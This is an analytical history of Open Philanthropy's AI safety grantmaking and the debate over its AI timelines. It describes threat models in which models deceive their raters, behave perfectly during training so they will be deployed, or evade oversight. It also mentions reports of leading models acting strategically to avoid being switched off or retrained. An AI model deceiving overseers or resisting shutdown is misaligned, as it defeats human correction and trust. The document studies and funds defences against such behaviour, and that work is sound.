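This is a good reason not to count on honesty, but it doesn't show that deception is likely. The likelihood depends on how often raters make mistakes, how much a model gains by exploiting those mistakes, and how strongly training favours simple strategies. Nobody had good measurements of these in 2022. Cotra also expected the evidence to stay ambiguous. If researchers kept removing bad behaviours until they couldn't find any more, optimists would conclude that the model was safe, while pessimists would conclude that it had learned to pass the tests.

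Cotra's argument depends only weakly on when transformative AI arrives. She often pictured the scenario in the late 2020s with a very fast takeoff, which was earlier and faster than she expected. She put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%, and thought her main conclusions would also apply to slower scenarios. A shorter timeline makes the problem worse because it leaves less time to develop safer training methods.

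### The 2021 call

Open Philanthropy had already paid for research on this problem before Cotra published her essay. It released a call for alignment projects on 28 October 2021 (*Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, Bergal 2021). Bergal and her colleague Nick Beckstead wrote most of the call, Cotra helped with the part on human feedback, and Jacob Steinhardt helped with the part on measuring risks. Steinhardt was one of the three friends whose judgement had shaped Karnofsky's 10% estimate in 2016. Open Philanthropy also asked users of the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, to comment on a draft (*Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy's AI alignment RFP*).

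Beckstead and Bergal explained their motivation in Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* and warned that their colleagues might not share all of it. They worried that systems with dangerous goals might be cheaper or quicker to build than trustworthy ones, which would give companies and militaries reasons to use the dangerous systems anyway. Carlsmith had put a similar step in his risk estimate at 40%. Beckstead and Bergal wanted research that would make trustworthy systems easier to build.

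They described four ways in which training on human ratings could fail. Imagine an AI system that learns to manage a company's accounts:

- **Inadequate feedback.** The system's decisions have consequences too complicated for its raters to check, so they reward bad decisions by mistake.
- **Deceiving the raters.** The system has learned the wrong goal and understands its raters, so it produces accounts that look good to them but are false.
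- **Competent misgeneralisation.** The system does well throughout training, but in a new situation it skilfully pursues something its designers never wanted.
- **Deceptive misgeneralisation.** The system deliberately behaves perfectly during training so that the company will put it to use.

Applicants had to choose one of four research directions.

| Direction | Failure it was meant to address | Work that Open Philanthropy had in mind |
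|---|---|---|
| Measuring and forecasting risks | Any of the four | Tracking how unintended behaviour changes as models improve |
| Improving human feedback | Inadequate feedback | Ways to rate work that people would struggle to check by themselves |
| Interpretability | Mainly competent misgeneralisation | Working out which calculations a network performs |
| Truthful and honest AI | Mainly inadequate feedback | Models that accurately report what they believe and what their actions will lead to |

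Two of the four failures involve deliberate deception, yet no direction focused on it. One likely reason is that the models of 2021 couldn't plan such deception. Open Philanthropy suggested that applicants use GPT-2 or GPT-J-6B, or pay for access to OpenAI's larger models. Cotra wrote a year later that even GPT-3, one of those larger models, seemed to have little understanding of its own situation.

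Applicants could request up to $1 million over two years. They had to explain how a successful project would help prevent one of these failures or otherwise make it less likely that AI takes power from people, and staff promised to examine this explanation critically. This standard was stricter than the rule of thumb Cotra later described, under which a researcher's talent and concern for safety were often enough to justify a grant.

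### The grants that followed

In April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $14,459,002 for these projects (*Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, 2022). By March 2024 it had raised the total to $15,700,072. Its later list names 23 recipients, all at universities or research institutes. Eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback, five on interpretability and two on measuring risks, and one was listed under "other".

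David Bau of Northeastern University was one of the five who worked on interpretability. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models.

Only two of the named recipients worked on measuring and forecasting risks, although this direction was the closest to Open Philanthropy's own research. Beckstead and Bergal had hoped such work would show where to direct later research and produce better arguments for worrying about particular risks. Perhaps few people applied, or few had good ideas. Cotra later organised the $25 million benchmark programme around a similar need for evidence.

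The 2021 call is one of the clearest cases of Open Philanthropy citing its own reports in a request for proposals. Beckstead and Bergal cited Cotra's 2020 report, two of Davidson's reports and the "most important century" series to support the claim that AI might do most productive work "later this century". They cited a draft of Carlsmith's report as a source on the danger of power-seeking AI.

But the claim about timing is so modest that the call hardly depended on it. Even Davidson's low estimate, a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2100, would have been enough to call it plausible. The story about deception also predated the reports. Beckstead and Bergal quoted a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which an unfriendly AI behaves well so that people will release it. They could have chosen the same four directions without Open Philanthropy's reports on timelines.

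### The 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's next general call for technical safety research, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), was much larger. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. The call listed 21 research areas in five clusters, and marked eight areas as favourites and three as areas where grants would be hard to get.

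Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the work. First, AI systems might be able to do most of the tasks of today's office and research workers within a few years, and people would need to keep such systems under control. Second, those systems might then help build far more capable ones, on which many safety methods would stop working. In support of the second reason, Open Philanthropy cited Cotra and two outside papers for the claim that capable systems could defeat training on human ratings by tricking the raters.

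Open Philanthropy did not organise the call around Cotra's argument, but each cluster roughly matches a point at which her story could go differently.

| Cluster | Areas | Favourites | The problem in the threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | Ordinary safety training leaves situations in which the model still misbehaves. |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | The model learns to get good ratings instead of following its developers' intentions. |
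| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | People judge the model by its behaviour because they can't see what produces it. |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | The model meets situations in use that nobody tested. |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | Existing safety methods fail once AI is far more capable than people. |

The cluster on sophisticated misbehaviour covers ways in which future models might evade human oversight, and how developers could detect or prevent this.

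Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a companion guide to technical AI safety (TAIS), explains what staff wanted in each area and suggests about a hundred projects. It states several times that staff were mainly interested in "competent" violations, in which a model skilfully does something its developers tried to forbid. They cared less about models that misunderstand an instruction or make things up, because they expected such mistakes to become rarer as models improved. Cotra had similarly argued in 2022 that the takeover she feared would come from a model that applied its training well in a new setting, so better models would make such a takeover more likely.

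### Making a model safe against inputs nobody has found

The usual way to make a model more reliable is adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Cotra had included adversarial training among the basic precautions that would not prevent a takeover, because a model might learn to recognise the tests. Open Philanthropy's more immediate objections were that it didn't protect language models well against new kinds of attack and made them less capable in general. In the long run, it might also become impossible to search for every dangerous input.

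Finding alternatives was therefore one of the eight favourite areas. Before a neural network produces an answer, it turns the input into long lists of numbers called activations. In latent adversarial training, one such alternative, researchers make the model misbehave by changing these numbers directly, without having to find words that would cause the problem. They then train the model to behave well despite the change.

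It is hard to decide how far to change the activations. Researchers who allow only small changes may miss dangerous states that an unusual input would produce, but allowing large ones may lead them to spend their time on states that no real input could produce. Open Philanthropy suggested studying which activations occur in practice and searching among patterns that resemble them. A successful project might, for example, produce a model that never helps anyone make a bomb, whatever they type.

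### Estimating the chance of something too rare to see

Another favourite area is behaviour too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a billion requests. A company that tests it on a million requests has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If customers then make ten billion requests, the company should expect it to happen about ten times.

Researchers can do better by testing the kinds of request most likely to cause failures. If they make these a thousand times more common than usual, they can divide the failure rate they observe by a thousand to estimate the true rate. But they need to know roughly which kinds of request to test. They could instead record the model's activations on ordinary requests, estimate how widely those activations vary, and calculate how often the activations would be extreme enough to cause a disaster.

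Wu and Hilton had found that choosing the requests worked better than using activations. Open Philanthropy was still more enthusiastic about using activations, because that approach might work for behaviour so rare, or with such complicated causes, that nobody could find a single example. It encouraged applicants to start with events common enough to count directly, so they could check their estimates.

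If such methods worked, they would help with the ambiguity that worried Cotra. A company could estimate how often a model might behave disastrously, whereas now it may only have a record of tests the model passed. But statistical methods can't help much if the situations that trigger the behaviour are nothing like the ones researchers studied.

### Asking interpretability to prove its worth

In 2021 Open Philanthropy mostly wanted interpretability researchers to explain how networks work, for example by finding small structures that carry out calculations people can understand. By 2025 it most favoured interpretability work that put such knowledge to use. Applicants could try to change a model's behaviour, find inputs that cause problems or remove dangerous knowledge from the model. They had to compare their results with those of the best methods that don't look inside the model.

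This requirement was hard to meet because simpler methods often did better. Durmus and colleagues had tried to reduce bias in a model by adjusting its internal features, but this worked no better than giving the model careful instructions. Open Philanthropy wanted to know where methods that work on a model's internals would succeed when instructions and further training failed. It also welcomed research into why existing techniques fell short.

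Bau's research belongs to this wider field, as does that of Monte MacDiarmid, whose interpretability work Open Philanthropy had funded in 2022. The 2025 guide cites later work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on using a model's activations to detect when a hidden trigger has made it give harmful answers. At least one early grantee therefore later produced the kind of practical result that Open Philanthropy wanted more of in 2025.

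The guide sets an equally strict standard for unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, such as virology that could help someone make a biological weapon. Several groups had found that existing methods only made the knowledge harder to reach. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to test whether attackers with the model's weights and some of the removed facts could recover the others, which would show that the model still contained them. A method that passed this test would make a stolen model less dangerous, even if the thief retrained it.

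### What changed between the calls

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research areas | 4 | 21 |
| Money | $15.7 million in grants | Roughly $40 million planned |
| Usual size of a grant | Up to $1 million | $50,000 to $5 million |
| What it could pay for | Individual projects | Projects, computing, new university laboratories, and new or existing organisations |
| First step for applicants | A description of two to five pages | A 300-word expression of interest |
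| In-house research cited | Reports on timelines, growth and risk | Writing by Cotra and Carlsmith on how AI might deceive people |
| When advanced AI might arrive | "Later this century" | Perhaps within a few years |

New experimental results explain many of the changes in subject. Open Philanthropy asked for alternatives to adversarial training because it had performed badly on language models, and set harder tests for interpretability and unlearning because earlier methods had given disappointing results. There was also more evidence for the concern about human ratings. Saunders and colleagues had found that raters overlook many errors in text written by models, including critical ones, and Wen and colleagues had preliminary evidence that training can teach models to exploit this weakness. Such studies were making it possible to measure the fourth step of Cotra's argument.

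Better models made other new areas possible. In 2021 there were hardly any AI agents to study, and models didn't write out long chains of reasoning before they answered. By 2025 models worked as agents and wrote out their reasoning. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that recent advances had let researchers study concrete examples of long-predicted risks. In his review of 2024, Berger mentioned early evidence that leading models sometimes acted strategically to avoid being switched off or retrained.

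The in-house reports explain much less of the changes. They better explain what stayed the same, since the 2021 call already included the basic story of hidden goals. Even for that continuity, they were one source among several. Open Philanthropy cited Cotra and Carlsmith alongside outside researchers, and Cotra said Paul Christiano had influenced her views on alignment more than anyone else.

One new area addressed the objection to Cotra's argument almost directly. It covered theoretical research on which strategies training tends to produce, including how likely models are to pretend to share their developers' goals. Open Philanthropy wrote that people had discussed this question before without a strong theoretical basis, and cited Carlsmith's discussion as one example.

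At the same time, it made grants harder to get for the research that most resembled the worldview investigations. One of the three discouraged areas was conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, which included new threat models and detailed scenarios of the kind Cotra had written. Staff thought that some of this work had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that they might not be able to tell good proposals from bad ones. The governance call still invited proposals on threat models, but the technical team, which by then had a new leader, preferred experiments to more reports.

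### Whether the 2025 call depended on a timeline

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. It argued mostly from how quickly AI systems had been improving, and didn't cite Cotra's or Davidson's forecasts in support. Its reason for studying near-human-level agents is much stronger if they are only a few years away, so the 2025 call depended more on a short timeline than the 2021 call had.

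Open Philanthropy had a different reason for funding basic research. Such research often takes decades to produce anything useful, which is a concern if timelines are short. Open Philanthropy argued that there might still be enough time if AI took many years to become dangerously superhuman or if society chose to slow its development. If progress was fast, AI assistants might finish the research, and work done beforehand could make those assistants more reliable. It therefore had some justification for these grants under almost any timeline, although the argument about AI assistants assumes that people could trust their work.

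Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it also favoured subjects its grant evaluators were familiar with when choosing the 21 areas, and that these areas were not necessarily the most important. A different team with the same beliefs about timelines and risk could have chosen quite different areas.

### The rise in technical safety grants

The call closed on 15 April 2025, though Open Philanthropy kept the form open until 15 July, mainly for people it had asked to revise their applications. In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger reported that technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 money went to more than 200 grants, averaging less than $800,000 each.

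Berger wrote that the call had "helped" to more than triple the total, which seems fair. If Open Philanthropy had spent the planned $40 million on the call, its other technical safety grants in 2025 would have come to $117 million, more than twice the total for 2024. Either it spent far more on the call than planned, which staff had said was possible, or much of the growth came from elsewhere. For example, Open Philanthropy had a separate call open at around the same time for better tests of AI capabilities.

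The comparison also makes the growth in safety methods hard to judge. About $25 million of the 2024 money went to benchmarks for AI agents, leaving only about $21 million for everything else.

Berger explained that in early 2025, the team saw that more capable AI was making safety experiments easier. They issued the call because they concluded that the field's main obstacle was no longer a lack of useful research ideas but a lack of money and people. In 2016, by contrast, Karnofsky had seen few projects ready for funding. Berger's explanation didn't mention any of the in-house reports.

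He also partly credited a quicker process. The technical team had changed how it approved grants under the call, and by March 2026 other teams were considering a similar change.

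## December 2025: The dispute over whether the reports controlled funding

In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad forecasts decide which AI work it funded. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, wrote that its timelines had been too long and its estimates of the risk too low, and that these beliefs "were in control of funding". He had been making this criticism in private. He posted it on the websites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the people involved write, and asked them to correct him before he published a fuller version.

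### The charge and what would refute it

Yudkowsky's main examples were Cotra's 2020 median timeline of about 30 years and Carlsmith's 5% estimate of catastrophe. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should argue from those premises if it wanted money.

He also said he would change his mind if somebody showed that before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had power over a substantial amount of funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Staff being free to disagree would not count. A public statement that transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 would not count either. He compared that to an expert on a sinking ship conceding a 10% chance of serious flooding within a week.

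In the forum comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he said he chose ChatGPT as the cut-off because he thought it had changed which opinions people could hold without embarrassment. He therefore considered Open Philanthropy's later beliefs poor evidence of how it had formed its earlier ones.

Yudkowsky's test combines what the staff believed with which scenarios they spent money on. The two can differ, because staff who expected transformative AI in 2050 could still have spent most of their budget preparing for it to arrive in 2030. Much of the disagreement in the replies results from this difference.

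### What people close to the funder remembered

Karnofsky had the most direct knowledge, since he oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022. He had joined Anthropic by the time he replied, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. In the LessWrong comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he pointed readers to his 2021 forecast of at least a 10% chance by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He now put the chance at more than 50% by about 2031, and accepted that his old view might count as "bad AI timelines".

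His published median was therefore about ten years later than Cotra's, which supports Yudkowsky's recollection that the leaders who disagreed with her mostly had longer timelines. The evidence on risk counts against Yudkowsky's account. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

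Karnofsky mainly objected that a poor forecast does not imply poor decisions. He compared a funder to a trader, who can decide whether to buy a share and how to limit losses without precisely forecasting its price. He had thought a 10–50% chance by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action, and said he had spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted less policy work and some wanted to give money away as fast as possible.

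The most detailed rebuttal came from a commenter called Buck, almost certainly Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a safety research group that Open Philanthropy has funded. He wrote that scenarios with timelines under 30 years or a risk above 10% had strongly affected Open Philanthropy's decisions. He said many staff thought these scenarios were likely, and many also thought they were easier to do something about. He thought most of the AI safety money had been aimed at them. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 reasoning about a 10% chance within 20 years, but acknowledged that he had given evidence for only some of his claims.

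Rohin Shah, who used to work at the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy funded, partly agreed with Yudkowsky. (He can be identified from his link to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*.) He thought it fair to say that around 2020 the organisation had a median AI timeline of about 30 years and put the risk at about 10%. But he doubted that this had much effect on grants for technical research, since almost everyone prefers to prepare for the earlier and more dangerous scenarios. He also remembered someone at Open Philanthropy declining to give him their opinion on a question because they didn't want grantees to adapt their views to the funder's. Yudkowsky remembered staff telling MIRI to do almost the opposite. Both memories could be accurate if they concern different people or years.

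MacAskill replied that in 2017 some close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff had timelines of 10–20 years, and that people in its circle generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report. That same year, Toby Ord, a philosopher then at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked well-known staff there for their timelines. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. This is good evidence against Yudkowsky's broader claim that effective altruists in Oxford had long timelines, but the institute received money from Open Philanthropy and did not decide who else got it. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from AI was 10%, the threshold Yudkowsky had used.

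Davidson's takeoff report was another possible counterexample, because Shah thought it implied considerably shorter timelines than Cotra's. Open Philanthropy published it about two months after ChatGPT appeared, but probably hadn't been waiting for such views to become respectable. A commenter who had done much of the engineering said that the basic model and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and testing the results, and the report was almost final before ChatGPT appeared. This history doesn't show that the model influenced any grants before the report was published.

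Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI forecasts, disagreed that the timelines were bad. He pointed out that Cotra's report used a demanding definition of transformative AI, which required that the world economy be able to grow by 20–30% a year. He still thought a median of about 2050 was reasonable under that definition, and his own was around 2045. If he is right, Yudkowsky's complaint about the forecast is weaker, but the forecast could still have controlled funding.

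Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and argued that a funder who tells applicants the danger is probably distant but offers them money just in case tends to get papers that do more harm than good. He said applicants also learn to say what the funder wants to hear. One person replied that this was a poor description of the staff's attitudes at the time. Neither side named a grant that would help settle the dispute.

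### Why a funder might prepare for unlikely scenarios

Shah and Shlegeris's argument depends on both how likely each scenario is and how much a grant can achieve in it. Today's funder may make a large difference if transformative AI comes early, because few other people will have had time to prepare. If it comes late, many others will have worked on the problem, and some of today's research will be out of date.

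Suppose a funder accepts Cotra's 2020 timeline, and each doubling of the money spent preparing for a scenario does a fixed amount of good if that scenario happens. The funder would then do the most good by dividing the money among scenarios in proportion to each one's probability multiplied by the good each doubling would do if it happened.

| When transformative AI arrives | Probability | Good done by each doubling, if it happens | Probability × good | Share of AI budget |
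|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2036 | 15% | 50 | 7.5 | 60% |
| 2036–2050 | 35% | 10 | 3.5 | 28% |
| After 2050 or never | 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 12% |

This funder should spend 60% of its AI budget on a scenario it thinks has a 15% chance of happening. If money did the same amount of good in all three scenarios, the right share would be 15%.

Timelines still matter in this example. Suppose the funder comes to believe that the early scenario has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each. The early scenario's share of the AI budget should then rise from 60% to about 88%. The AI budget should also grow, because AI's total score rises from 12.5 to about 28. If the funder's other causes together score 12.5, AI's share of total spending should rise from 50% to 69%, and the early scenario would get 61% of all spending, up from 30%.

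A funder with a 2050 median could therefore put most of its AI money into early scenarios, as Shlegeris described, and still spend only half as much on them as it would with the shorter timeline. Shah's argument is about choosing between technical research projects, so timelines could still affect the size of the budget. That effect may have been small, since Cotra wrote in 2022 that Open Philanthropy had wanted to spend more on AI than it could, even on her old estimates.

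The assumption that early scenarios are easier to influence is also open to question. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that some work for longer timelines is more useful if it starts now than if it is put off. In the example, if each doubling of spending on the latest scenario did 15 units of good instead of 3, the early scenario's share of the AI budget would fall from 60% to 41%. The replies to Yudkowsky are evidence that staff believed early scenarios were easier to influence, but nobody offered numbers to support that belief.

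### The AI Worldviews Contest

Yudkowsky also complained about the essay contest that Open Philanthropy launched in March 2023 to find challenges to its views on AI. He said it had predictably given all the money to people who argued for longer timelines or lower risk.

The six winning entries named in Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* shared $225,000.

| Prize | Winner | Main argument |
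|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Interest rates suggest that financial markets don't expect transformative AI in the next few decades. |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in AI abilities that safety methods can't keep up with. |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI systems are very unlikely to end up deceiving their developers about their goals by default. |
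| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparisons with other kinds of events suggest a fairly low starting estimate for an AI catastrophe. |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people probably poses no existential risk. |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Taking proper account of uncertainty makes low-risk futures more likely than the usual estimates imply. |

Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the winning entries. One argued against short timelines, and five argued that some part of the risk was lower than people feared. At least one losing entry, by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, listed disagreements with Cotra's report that led him to shorter timelines.

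Schukraft answered a similar complaint in the comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement of the winners. He wrote that the judges had wanted the best challenges to the organisation's worldview, so it was not surprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the staff were. This is only a partial answer, because a challenge could also come from someone more worried. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for artificial general intelligence by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070, so an essay that made a good case for 80% on either question would have challenged all of them.

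Yudkowsky's explanation was that Open Philanthropy wanted to look open to criticism but would reward it only in the more respectable direction. The sceptical essays may simply have been better. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that another panel could reasonably have picked different winners, and that the judges liked some essays for their clear arguments despite rejecting the conclusions. The contest took place after ChatGPT's release, so by Yudkowsky's own rule it is weak evidence about the earlier period.

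He similarly suspected that the superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, might have sensed which kind of disagreement the funder wanted in the 2022 forecasting tournament that won the separate $75,000 prize. A commenter replied that the superforecasters had expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion by 2025. People trying to please Open Philanthropy would presumably have stayed closer to its forecasts. Yudkowsky accepted that this made an honest mistake more likely.

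Open Philanthropy later misdescribed these awards. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that it had held a contest and "awarded the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute". The institute's $75,000 was the largest single award, but the announcement of the winners describes it as falling outside the contest, whose top prizes were two of $50,000. The mistake makes it seem that the contest rewarded a broad test of expert opinion, when all its prizes went to essays.

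There is no sign that the contest changed any grants. Schukraft wrote that the winning essays had not changed even the judges' views "a ton". The institute's prize doesn't explain its early funding, because Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million for its future research in December 2022, before the contest opened. Spending on technical safety rose sharply in 2025, although most of the winning arguments were reasons to worry less.

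### MIRI's funding as a test

MIRI's grants should offer the best test of Yudkowsky's charge, because he said the reports controlled MIRI's chances of funding. The evidence from 2016 does not fit the charge well. Open Philanthropy's advisers judged MIRI's research partly by how useful it would be if AI came early, and its poor rating on that measure was one reason the grant that year was small.

People in the LessWrong thread suggested a different reason. One recalled that Open Philanthropy had chosen the low end of a range from $500,000 to $1.5 million because of the signal a larger grant would send. The same person had heard a rumour that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility if it seemed too close to MIRI. If the rumour is true, MIRI's reputation affected the grant more than anyone's median AI timeline did.

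MIRI's support then grew, and in April 2020 it announced a grant of about $7.7 million over two years, its largest until then. Cotra was already working on her report but hadn't released the draft. If the reports damaged MIRI's chances, they must have done so in later decisions, and nobody in either thread identified such a decision.

Even a later refusal would be hard to interpret, because a grantee might have lost support for reasons unrelated to forecasts. In the podcast *Bandwidth rules everything around me*, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, claimed that Moskovitz became more worried about reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund.

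### Which memories the grants can confirm

Most people in the dispute were describing events from three to nine years earlier, and several had reputations to defend. Their accounts are useful evidence of how they understood Open Philanthropy's decisions and of arguments that staff never published, but weaker evidence of why a particular grant was approved, especially when they were not involved in the decision. Even Berger and Oehlsen, who ran the organisation, got the details of a prize wrong two years later.

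One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI. According to the commenter, the speakers took short timelines seriously but didn't want to say so publicly, in case this encouraged others to build AI without convincing them that it was dangerous. If that is right, the published reports may give a misleading picture of what people around the funder believed. But the commenter could not reveal who the speakers were, so the account may never be checked.

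Shlegeris also claimed that most of the money was aimed at shorter timelines or higher risk. Of the roughly $100 million in identified AI grants before 2020, about 30% went to OpenAI, and staff explicitly justified that grant by the possibility of transformative AI within 20 years. About 55% went to CSET, and staff gave no date for transformative AI when they explained that funding. Their published reasons therefore support his claim for less than a third of the money and leave most of the rest unclear.

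The OpenAI grant is probably the best counterexample to Yudkowsky's charge. It was large, it came more than five years before ChatGPT, and its size depended partly on a scenario in which advanced AI arrived early. Yudkowsky would probably not accept this counterexample, because the staff didn't call that scenario more likely than not. The grant also came three years before the first timeline report, so it can't show how the reports affected later decisions.

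Signs of Karnofsky's planning for three, five or ten years are harder to find in the budget. His early 2023 explanation of the longtermist budget did not mention timelines. His planning may have affected which projects he chose more than how fast he spent. Internal memos from those years could confirm this.

Yudkowsky has a stronger case about publicity. Shah said that Open Philanthropy published its reports to improve the discussion, not to promote their conclusions. But Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive when he presented his 2021 forecast to a wide audience. He treated the forecast as a reason for urgency, which it was compared with most people's views at the time, but he was still publicly endorsing a median almost 40 years away.

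Cotra's account of the early technical grants counts against both sides. She said most of these grants followed rules of thumb about researchers. If so, neither her 2050 median nor a deliberate focus on earlier scenarios guided most of them very closely.

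## 2025–2026: Shorter timelines and faster spending

In March 2025 Berger wrote that Good Ventures was approaching the pace at which Tuna and Moskovitz could give away their fortune during their lifetimes. Tuna later said something similar to Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre. But that pace could be far too slow if transformative AI is only a few years away, and Berger left open whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster.

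Oehlsen took over the AI programmes that month. In a September 2026 post for Coefficient Giving, she announced that her teams were urgently expanding their work. They were on track to commit over $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and had committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

### A cautious forecast in March 2026

Six months before Oehlsen's post, Berger had warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026". He wrote in his March letter for Coefficient Giving that Good Ventures was eager to give faster, but that grantmakers had too little time, which they could use either to expand existing grantees or to help start new organisations. New organisations take far more work per dollar at first, but Berger thought they could absorb more money later. He hoped AI giving would rise in 2026, but preferred growth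 in 2027 and 2028 if he had to choose.

This caution had ended by May, when Muehlhauser (2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that he expected Coefficient Giving to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants that year. He began with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. He added that many employees of leading AI companies expected AI to fully automate AI research within a year or two.

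News about AI was probably only part of the reason for the change. Oehlsen's deputy, George Rosenfeld, and their colleague Ryan Fugate led a project that spring to speed up grantmaking. Staff also found a way to avoid the choice Berger had described, because a very large grant to a new organisation both spends a lot of money and adds capacity for later.

### The reasons leaders gave

Berger and Oehlsen gave overlapping reasons for moving faster.

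| Reason | Berger, March 2026 | Oehlsen, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured AI progress | Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and METR's estimates of how long a software task AI can complete half the time | Rapid progress in capabilities |
| Agentic coding | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had helped build another Anthropic product | The rise of agentic coding |
| AI companies' revenue | Not given | Unprecedented growth |
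| Personal use of AI | Not given | Her own daily use |
| Other people's forecasts | People with short timelines had been more accurate than he had | Many experts expected transformative AI sooner than before |
| New donors | The AI boom seemed likely to bring a surge of philanthropy | A possible wave of new funding |
| In-house timeline reports | Not given | Not given |

The evidence from coding bears most directly on short timelines, because agents that can do much of an engineer's work might soon speed up AI research. Revenue is less direct evidence. It shows that customers find the systems useful and helps companies pay for larger training runs, but it can grow quickly while AI still lacks important abilities. Personal experience is hard for others to check, though it may well have persuaded Oehlsen.

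Berger had spent most of his career at the organisation on global health, and had at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In each of the last few years he had half expected AI progress to slow down, and it hadn't. By March 2026 he considered continued rapid progress the default, though he acknowledged that this kind of extrapolation can drive financial bubbles.

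The in-house timeline reports would have given only limited support for this urgency. Even Cotra's shortened timeline had a median of about 2040, whereas the leaders were now preparing for transformative AI within a few years. The reports may still have helped indirectly, because staff who had discussed automated AI research for years could probably recognise its early signs sooner. Berger told Smith that the world was now seeing what his colleagues had predicted many years earlier (Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

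### The researchers leave

Most of the acceleration happened after Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith had left in 2025. As Berger pointed out, a theoretical paper is far from a funding plan. A grantmaker who fully agreed with a paper on using AI systems for safety research would still have to choose which research to automate, find people to check the results, and decide how much computing power to buy and when.

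When Oehlsen described her changes in September 2026, she did not mention rebuilding the research team, which Berger had called a possible priority for the year. Grantmakers seem to have taken on some of the team's work instead. Muehlhauser expected most of his team's extra time to go to planning for particular areas, such as information security, and creating projects to fill gaps. This work is closer to a funding plan than Cotra's or Davidson's forecasts were, but grantmakers who also do research have less time to question the beliefs behind their plans.

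### Why future donations are a reason to spend now

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, published an essay arguing that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. Berger discussed the essay that July with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger thought donors connected with OpenAI and Anthropic might hold about $400 billion for philanthropy. Spending 10% of that a year would come to $40 billion, roughly five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

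Berger concluded that donors who already had cash should probably spend it faster, because the best funding gaps may be gone once other donors arrive, and because grants made now can build organisations able to use the later money. Oehlsen similarly thought money received now was worth more than money arriving in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

An invented example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose donors spend $1 billion a year on AI safety now, and new donors raise that to $4 billion a year in two years. Suppose also that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good and that the supply of projects doesn't change. An extra dollar will then do a quarter as much good as it does today. A dollar saved for those two years at 5% interest grows to $1.10, which will do only about 28% as much good as a dollar spent now. If the new donors never appear,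 the saved dollar will do about 10% more good than a dollar spent now. The funder should therefore spend now if it thinks the chance that the new donors will appear is above about 12%.

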